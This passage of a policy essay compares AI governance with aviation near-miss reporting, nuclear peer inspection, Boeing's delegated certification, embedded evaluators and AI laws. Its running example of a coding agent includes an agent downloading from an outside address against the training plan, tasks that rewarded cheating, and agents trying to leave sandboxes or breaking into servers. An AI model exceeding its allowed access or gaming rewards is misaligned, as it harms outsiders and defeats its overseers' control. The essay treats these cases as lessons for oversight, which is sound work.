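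The proposal was meant to strengthen reporting duties from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Many of the experts also thought current definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Vague definitions may lead companies to report too much to avoid blame, or too little if they fear a report will not have legal protection. A company can at least agree in advance with a suitable agency on whom to call and what to report.

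### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders test a company's claims without its permission. For example, researchers had to retrain models to discover how easily retraining restores knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data. A reviewer who can only send questions to a hosted model can't run this test.

Openness can also help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code often helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to hide and many programmers can help repair them. A hospital under attack could run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to a company or waiting for approval. Restrictions can also leave ordinary users with weaker protection while determined people get around them, as happened with the encryption export controls.

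The concern about power is harder to answer. If only a few companies have the best models, they decide who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. Wasil and colleagues accept that concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable if those firms aren't responsible. Vetted access does not solve this problem when the company does the vetting. An independent body such as IBBIS could do the vetting instead, and hear appeals from people it turned down.

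Open weights alone don't provide all these benefits. Outsiders often need the training data and logs to check a claim, and running a large model takes expensive chips.

Supporters of openness reasonably ask how much a release adds to what attackers already have. Before publishing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained one of them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other models. This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because users can train it to stop refusing.

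Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than rely on the argument that others have published similar work or soon will. This seems too strict when an equally capable model is already free to download, since withholding another protects nobody. But small additions can build up. If each new release is 10 per cent better at attacks than the last, ten releases make public models about 2.6 times as good at attacks, though no single laboratory has added much. Laboratories should therefore also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the best public model of two years ago.

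The table below gives a suggested starting point for each kind of decision. The last column lists what a laboratory should do to preserve the benefits of openness.

| Situation | Starting point | To preserve openness |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse is implausible | Full release | Explain anything withheld |
| Someone can repair the weakness | Private report, repair, publication | Set the publication date in advance |
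| There is no quick repair, but defenders need the details | Partial publication, with vetted access to the rest | Let an outside body choose who gets access |
| Even after hostile retraining, the model adds little to public ones | Open weights | Publish the comparison |
| The model adds a lot, but safeguards on a hosted service work | A public service, with vetted access to stronger abilities | Let reviewers test the weights and publish their findings |
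| The release would mainly help attackers, and no safeguard is adequate | No publication, and a warning to people who can prepare defences | Show it to outside reviewers and set a date to reconsider |

### The coding agent's weights

The coding-agent team gives the decision to its review panel. The agent's weights include everything in the company's stronger base model, so publishing them would in effect release that model too.

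The panel asks for a test of what a criminal could do with the weights. The team trains a copy of the agent to attack software, using sealed machines, and gives the best public model the same training. The agent then exploits 33 of 40 new practice programs and the public model exploits 19, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The team deletes both copies, and the panel refuses to publish the weights. The chief executive now has good reason to pay for the limit on outgoing data.

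One of the two colleagues objects that readers will have to take the paper's results on trust. The panel agrees this is a real loss, so it lets three outside research groups test the agent on the company's machines, design their own experiments and publish the results without approval, except for details of flaws that nobody has repaired yet. The team will publish the paper, the scorer's code and the 894 ordinary tasks, and share the 70 security tasks only with the three groups. The panel will repeat the comparison in a year, when public models may have caught up.

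While preparing the ordinary tasks for publication, the infrastructure engineer notices that one of the agent's repairs fixes a real flaw in a popular program for unpacking files. She privately reports the flaw to the program's volunteer maintainers, with the repair attached, and they agree to publish within 60 days. The team leaves that task out of the release until then.

The two colleagues considered the stray download and the 36 tasks that rewarded cheating to be mistakes, not results, so they left them out of their draft. Engineers at other laboratories may have the same faults in their systems.

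## Near-miss reporting and peer review between companies

The stray download was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A well-known case from aviation shows what can happen when other companies don't hear about one. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

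### How pilots report their mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for a reporting system. It asked NASA to run it, because people would report more freely if the regulator never saw their names. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
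2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. NASA returns the strip as proof that the person reported, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. The more useful reports go into a public database.

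Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA may not use any other report to punish someone. If it learns of the same violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on conditions set out in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The violation must have been unintentional and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence. The person must have had a clean record for the previous five years and have sent NASA a report within ten days. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it quickly.

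NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000. It has received more than 2.3 million in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Anyone copying the system will need experts who can pick out the few reports that require urgent action.

Some of the resulting changes are small and easy to trace. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so pilots would not mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA also says reports contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

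### Why the number of reports can mislead

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic reduced the number of flights (NASA, 2021). When reports rose again in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. NASA may have been right, but the increase alone can't confirm it, because the number of reports also depends on the number of flights.

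The number of reports equals the number of near misses multiplied by the share that people report. If an industry has 1,000 near misses one year and people report 10 per cent, then has 750 the next year and people report 20 per cent, reports rise from 100 to 150 although the work has become safer. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends, both for this reason and because nobody verifies most of them. Even senior pilots, for example, often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

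An AI company that rewarded teams for low near-miss counts would probably get fewer reports, whatever happened to the near misses.

Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, and NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people (Axios, *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say*, 2026). The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there, but did not analyse the data properly or act in time (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). Investigators also heard at a hearing that managers in the FAA's air traffic organisation often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad (Washington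 Examiner, *NTSB*). Staff there were reporting to their employer, which the NASA system was designed to avoid.

NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. The evidence that the system works is mainly individual hazards that were fixed after people reported them.

### Inspection by rivals

Nuclear power companies went further and let their competitors inspect them. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt every reactor owner, including those that ran their reactors well. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

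INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and operators from other companies' plants, who watch people at work and compare what they see with standards the industry has agreed on. If they find a serious gap, INPO writes it up as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant until the gap is closed. INPO also sends all its members reports of events at individual plants. It has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, its vice-president Jeff Place said in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

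INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the companies' chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive whose company runs a plant badly has to face peers who know the plant's grade and whose own businesses the plant endangers.

Reactor owners insure much of their property through a company they own jointly, and a poor grade from INPO can also raise their premiums. The owners therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety as well as a shared reputation to protect.

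### Better plants, uncertain cause

American nuclear plants improved after 1979. The average reactor produced about 56 per cent of its maximum output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. In the early 1980s a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2010 it usually had none.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every company with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no comparison group. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also demanded better training and control rooms and stationed inspectors at plants. In the 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep reactors running. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram later linked competition and mergers to a rise of about 10 per cent in operating performance.

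According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports INPO's claim, but such a model's result depends on what the researchers assume would have happened without INPO.

Peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania worked much better after the regulator acted. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the company's directors for changes, and the company's top executives left.

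The NRC may now be relying too heavily on INPO. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If that culture depends partly on fear of the regulator, cutting inspections could weaken it.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

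The corrosion at Davis-Besse had been growing for several years, and INPO had reviewed the plant during that time without finding it. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid and left some of them there, and rust particles had clogged air filters so quickly that workers had to change them every few days. The plant did not act on these signs, even though the industry already knew that boric acid could damage steel and the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found dangerous cracks in similar parts a year earlier.

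The NRC missed the corrosion too. It had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, then let the owner wait until February. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

INPO's reviewers came from the nuclear industry and may have shared its assumption that acid on a hot reactor lid would dry into harmless powder. People from rival AI companies could also share assumptions, such as that an agent doing something odd in a hacking test is simply doing the test. A review team should therefore include at least one person from outside the field and trace a few physical signs or log entries to their source instead of relying on what managers say.

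### What AI companies lack

David Victor, a political scientist on INPO's advisory board, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies build a similar body, starting with a few large American developers. These companies have a shared reputation to lose, but they lack several things that helped INPO.

AI developers have no shared insurer, and other developers owed nothing after the break-in at Hugging Face. American law requires all reactor owners to contribute to a compensation fund, so an accident at one reactor can cost the owner of every other reactor more than $100 million.

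AI companies also have no agreed measures of performance. An emergency shutdown means much the same thing at any reactor, but one AI company may count every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox while another counts only successful escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went out of bounds, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That total means little without a common definition of an incident and the number of hours the agents worked. Even INPO took decades to get complete data. The plants it works with, including foreign ones, did not all report the same figures until about 2023.

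The most serious gap is the lack of a credible regulator. Victor thinks firms in self-regulating industries act partly because they expect government to step in if they don't. He also thinks American government may have lost the ability to make this threat. Without that threat, a company can ignore a bad grade or decline to join. INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself in July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

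Finally, competition law makes AI companies wary of working together. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another their control rooms, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Dario Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could coordinate on safety, but Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. His concern is reasonable when rivals want to agree on how fast to develop their products. Sharing a description of a faulty sandbox setting gives them much less opportunity to restrict competition, especially if an independent body passes it on.

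Trade secrets are a more practical obstacle to inspections. Victor expects few companies to lend out their best engineers and suggests hiring independent ones. Reviewers could also avoid most secrets by examining how a company operates. For example, they could trigger an alert at night and time how long staff take to pause the run, without knowing how the model was trained.

### Joint bodies for AI

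Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. The Forum has not announced any system for grading its members or sending one company's staff to inspect another. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results, but they were reviewing products, whereas INPO's teams look mainly at how people run a plant.

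Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may set up a more ambitious body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The details come from unnamed sources, although OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. By mid-November the companies had not publicly announced a launch.

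SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models are likely to fall outside its first evaluations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

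The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but the White House plan for it stalled. Without enforcement powers or federal oversight, SAFA would resemble FINRA mainly in having members who write standards.

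Smaller companies have a further objection. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. SAFA could partly address this objection by giving smaller developers and outsiders seats on its board and publishing its standards for comment.

The oil industry's experience suggests that independence from lobbying groups is worth insisting on. Claims Journal (2010) reported that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the leaders of a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission wanted it to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group.

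In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in signing a declaration that promises early warnings about dangers. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed it, and it was unclear how it would be enforced, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### A near-miss report for AI research

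AI laboratories could start exchanging near-miss reports before any of these bodies is ready. They would first have to agree on four things.

**What counts.** A laboratory reports an event if any of these is true:

- An agent reached, or tried to reach, something outside its permitted area. Blocked attempts count too, as Mowshowitz proposed, because the block may fail next time.
- A safeguard failed or somebody had switched it off, even if nothing went wrong as a result.
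- Training rewarded cheating or other behaviour that could become dangerous.
- Somebody found a copy of the weights where there should have been none.
- Staff dismissed a warning that later proved correct, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

If agents make thousands of similar blocked attempts, the laboratory sends one full report on the first and a monthly total for the rest, together with the number of hours the agents worked.

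Near-miss reports would go to an independent centre, perhaps at a university, that has no power to punish laboratories and doesn't lobby for them. SAFA could write the form, but if it also enforces standards or certifies auditors, it should not see the names. The laboratories would pay for the centre, as the FAA pays for NASA's system, but would have no access to the original reports.

The employer promises not to punish an honest mistake that someone reports within ten days of noticing it. The promise excludes sabotage, theft and attempts to hide what happened. Protecting the company from lawsuits or official investigations would take legislation. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an Australian government review recommended exploring protections for people who report near misses, but the government's plans for an AI law did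 not specify whether the law would limit the use of what companies disclose.

Removing names also protects people less in AI than in aviation. A report from one of many thousands of airline pilots is hard to trace, but only a few companies train the largest models, and a detail such as the number of chips could identify the company. The centre should leave out such details and hold back some reports until it can publish several together.

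Within three days, the centre warns any laboratory that may have the same fault. Within 30 days, all members get an account of what happened, without names. The public gets one after 90 days, or later if a flaw that attackers could use still needs repair. These steps don't replace any report the law requires, or telling outsiders at once if an agent has harmed them.

Each report mainly helps other laboratories. Suppose a report takes two working days (0.4 weeks) to write, and each of four other laboratories has a 5 per cent chance of having the same fault, which would set it back 30 weeks through repairs and harm. If the report prevents this, it saves those four laboratories an average of six weeks in total, but saves no time for the laboratory that wrote it. If all five laboratories write one such report, each spends 0.4 weeks and saves an average of six. Membership in the reporting scheme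 should therefore depend on contributing, and a laboratory that never reports anything should have to explain why.

The coding-agent company agrees to try this with four other laboratories and a university security group. The stray download happened more than ten days ago, so the head of research extends the protection to events before the agreement. The infrastructure engineer, whose old setting caused the problem, writes the report.

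| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | During reinforcement learning, a coding agent downloaded a file from an outside address. The plan allowed no outside connection |
| How long was the route open? | Nine days, from the start of the run |
| Who noticed, and what stopped it? | The engineer on night duty noticed the download and paused the run by hand. No safeguard had blocked it |
| What harm did it do? | None that we found in the file or in nine days of network records |
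| What could have happened? | An agent able to exploit flaws could have attacked a stranger's server |
| Why did it happen? | We left a setting in place after testing the package tool. Our check before the run confirmed that packages came from the local copy, but did not try any other address |
| What have we changed? | We removed the setting. The check now tries 50 outside addresses from inside a sandbox, and the run can't start if any of them answers |
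| Who else should look? | Anyone who has replaced a live package connection with a local copy |
| What have we withheld? | Names, the model, the outside address and the number of chips |

She files a second report on the 36 tasks that gave full marks for printing the expected answers. It recommends having two engineers try to cheat on the tasks before training begins.

The university group passes on the first report the next day. Within a week, one of the four laboratories finds a similar leftover setting in a run due to start on Monday. A sixth laboratory, which trains larger models than any of them, turned down the invitation to join, so it never receives the warning.

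## Inspectors, auditors and legal duties

Nobody could make the sixth laboratory join the reporting scheme. A government can go much further and forbid the work until a company has met certain conditions, as the NRC does with American reactors. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through these steps:

1. **Design.** The owner submitted its plans for the reactors, the site and emergencies. The NRC granted the licence in February 2012, before the main construction work began.
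2. **Construction.** The licence listed nearly 400 inspections and tests that the first reactor had to pass, and NRC inspectors watched the work.
3. **Permission to load fuel.** The owner could not put fuel in the first reactor until August 2022, when the NRC confirmed that it had passed all of them.
4. **Operation.** The licence sets conditions for running the plant. If an emergency generator breaks down, for example, operators typically have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting down the reactor.

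Conditions like the one about the generator spare people a difficult decision under pressure. An AI laboratory could likewise agree in advance to stop a run if its monitoring has been down for ten minutes.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at each plant, traditionally at least two. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors move on after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They can't shut down a reactor themselves, but the NRC can order an immediate shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom. Plant owners pay for most of this through fees, but Congress sets the NRC's budget, and no owner can choose or dismiss its inspectors.

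Inspectors can still look in the wrong place. Residents were working at Davis-Besse while acid ate through the reactor lid.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The FAA approves the design of an aircraft before airlines may fly the aircraft. It has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. This is sensible up to a point, because the people who design a wing usually know most about it.

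The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger. Boeing was losing orders to Airbus and wanted to sell the MAX as an update that pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful without telling the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed, and those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

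False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing was changed, but it let airlines keep flying the planes while Boeing worked on a fix.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of responding Boeing employees who did certification checks for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress limited when the FAA can delegate checks on new safety-critical features and allowed fines for managers who interfere with delegated checks.

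Delegation has helped the FAA approve many very safe airliners, but it failed here because Boeing was in a hurry, employed the people making the checks and controlled what the regulator learned. AI developers are also in a hurry, and they choose their own evaluators.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. According to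 Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators the same employee-level access.

In negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

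Anthropic announced its first arrangement to give outside evaluators employee-like access on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms for the six METR staff. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

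| Who checks | Who chooses them | What they see | What they can publish | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | Whatever a regular employee can | The NRC publishes their reports | The NRC can order a shutdown |
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing's designs and tests | Nothing independently | They can refuse to approve an item |
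| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Their findings, with narrow redactions they can publicly question | None announced |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Material chosen for each assessment, such as code, training data and monitoring systems | Their findings, with confidential details removed | None announced |

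METR's access at Anthropic is close to a resident inspector's, but OpenAI's pilot with four organisations is much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Staff at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can speak to an inspector without their employer knowing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

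Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

The way evaluators are paid is another weakness. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and has discussed pilots in which non-profit evaluators would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose other business as well as the evaluation contract if it wrote a harsh report. Non-profits using their own money avoid that conflict but may not be able to afford enough staff. The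 NRC's method would deal with both problems, because companies pay a fee and somebody else picks the inspector.

In an early example of what deep access can achieve, METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

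Anthropic allowed METR to publish that disagreement, which counts in its favour. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check, but said the removed details could help other developers go faster. He added that the study began before the September commitment and is separate from it.

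If readers can't see the evidence, they have to rely on the evaluator's independence, and an evaluator who, unlike a resident inspector, needs an invitation is never fully independent. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the laws reach

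A law that covers only sales can leave people unprotected during research. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety data, and the drug never went on sale there. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. But American law put few limits on trials, and the company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on patients. At least 17 American children were born with defects. Congress tightened control of drug trials in 1962.

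Most AI rules also concentrate on release, although several reach some earlier work.

| Law or agreement | Main duties | Trigger | In force | Maximum penalty | Does it reach research before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; the plan is required only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Partly: the plan must cover risks from internal use |
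| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Similar | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Partly, as in California |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Normally more than 10²⁵ operations in training | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little: it exempts most research before a model reaches the market, but developers must notify regulators within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold |
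| EU code of practice | Detailed ways of meeting the Act, often including outside evaluation | A company signs it | Published July 2025 | None of its own | Yes, for signatories: they assess risks during development |
| White House accord | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour; work with an outside auditor or evaluator | A company signs it; six have | 29 September 2026 | None | Possibly: it doesn't specify how reviews should work |

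Illinois's SB 315 is another transparency measure of the Californian kind, which Anthropic also backed, according to The Decoder.

None of these rules requires a company to get permission before it starts a training run. Their definitions of an incident can also be narrow. The definition in California's SB 53 covers death or injury from a model that is out of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent could therefore break into another company's servers during a test without its developer having to report it under that law.

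The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The EU's maximum is at least 11 days' revenue. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the burden, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether it does.

States can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it comes after the harm.

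In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation to go further, with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower overall pace. He had earlier called for a government agency, patterned on the FAA, that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Zvi Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. The Boeing case suggests that who does this matters at least as much as how the duty is worded.

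### Inspection between countries

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. It emphasises strong verification, effective enforcement and ways to adapt as technology changes.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks, and inspectors watch them destroy the weapons and visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. Inspectors did less well with weapons that states hid. Syria joined in 2013 but did not declare everything, and its forces used chemical weapons again. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none has done so.

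The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies now also object that evaluators would expose their secrets.

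Inspectors had more success in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them wide rights of access. They traced foreign purchases and found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The purchase records helped because suppliers held copies that Iraq couldn't alter. AI inspectors could similarly compare a developer's account of its training runs with records from its chip and electricity suppliers.

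### Whether to license AI research

President Trump has praised AI companies for their "self-policing", and voluntary measures can take effect faster than laws. METR had its new access at Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's promise, while New York's law takes effect a year after the governor signed it. Nuclear operators' inspections of one another also suggest that an industry can raise its own standards. But a regulator also oversaw those operators, and they couldn't leave the scheme without attracting its attention. An AI company can more easily abandon a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in February with its pledge to pause.

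Another objection to strict rules is that they would lock in immature methods. The best evidence for this comes from evaluators. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as systems grow more complex.

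Licensing can lag behind technology even in nuclear power, where reactor designs change slowly. The American company NuScale spent about $500 million preparing a small reactor design for approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the 50-megawatt version in January 2023, six years after the company applied. By then NuScale wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, which the commission approved only in May 2025. If an AI developer had to wait that long, its model would be obsolete before it was licensed.

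This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weak one against giving inspectors a right of entry, which has worked at nuclear plants through decades of changes in equipment. A legislature could set the duties to admit inspectors, keep records and report accidents in law, and let an expert agency update the tests.

People who favour licensing argue that a company can't afford to be much more careful than its competitors unless someone forces them all to be. Two cases support this argument. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, peer pressure did little until the NRC stepped in. With thalidomide, a reviewer with the power to refuse approval held out against a company that wanted to start selling the drug.

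The 737 MAX was licensed, however, and competition still led Boeing to cut corners. A licence restrains a company only if the regulator has enough independent experts to understand what it is approving. AI regulators would have to compete for those experts with some of the world's richest companies. Licensing could also protect those companies from smaller rivals that can't afford the process. Requiring licences only for the largest training runs would reduce this problem.

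### An inspector for the coding agent

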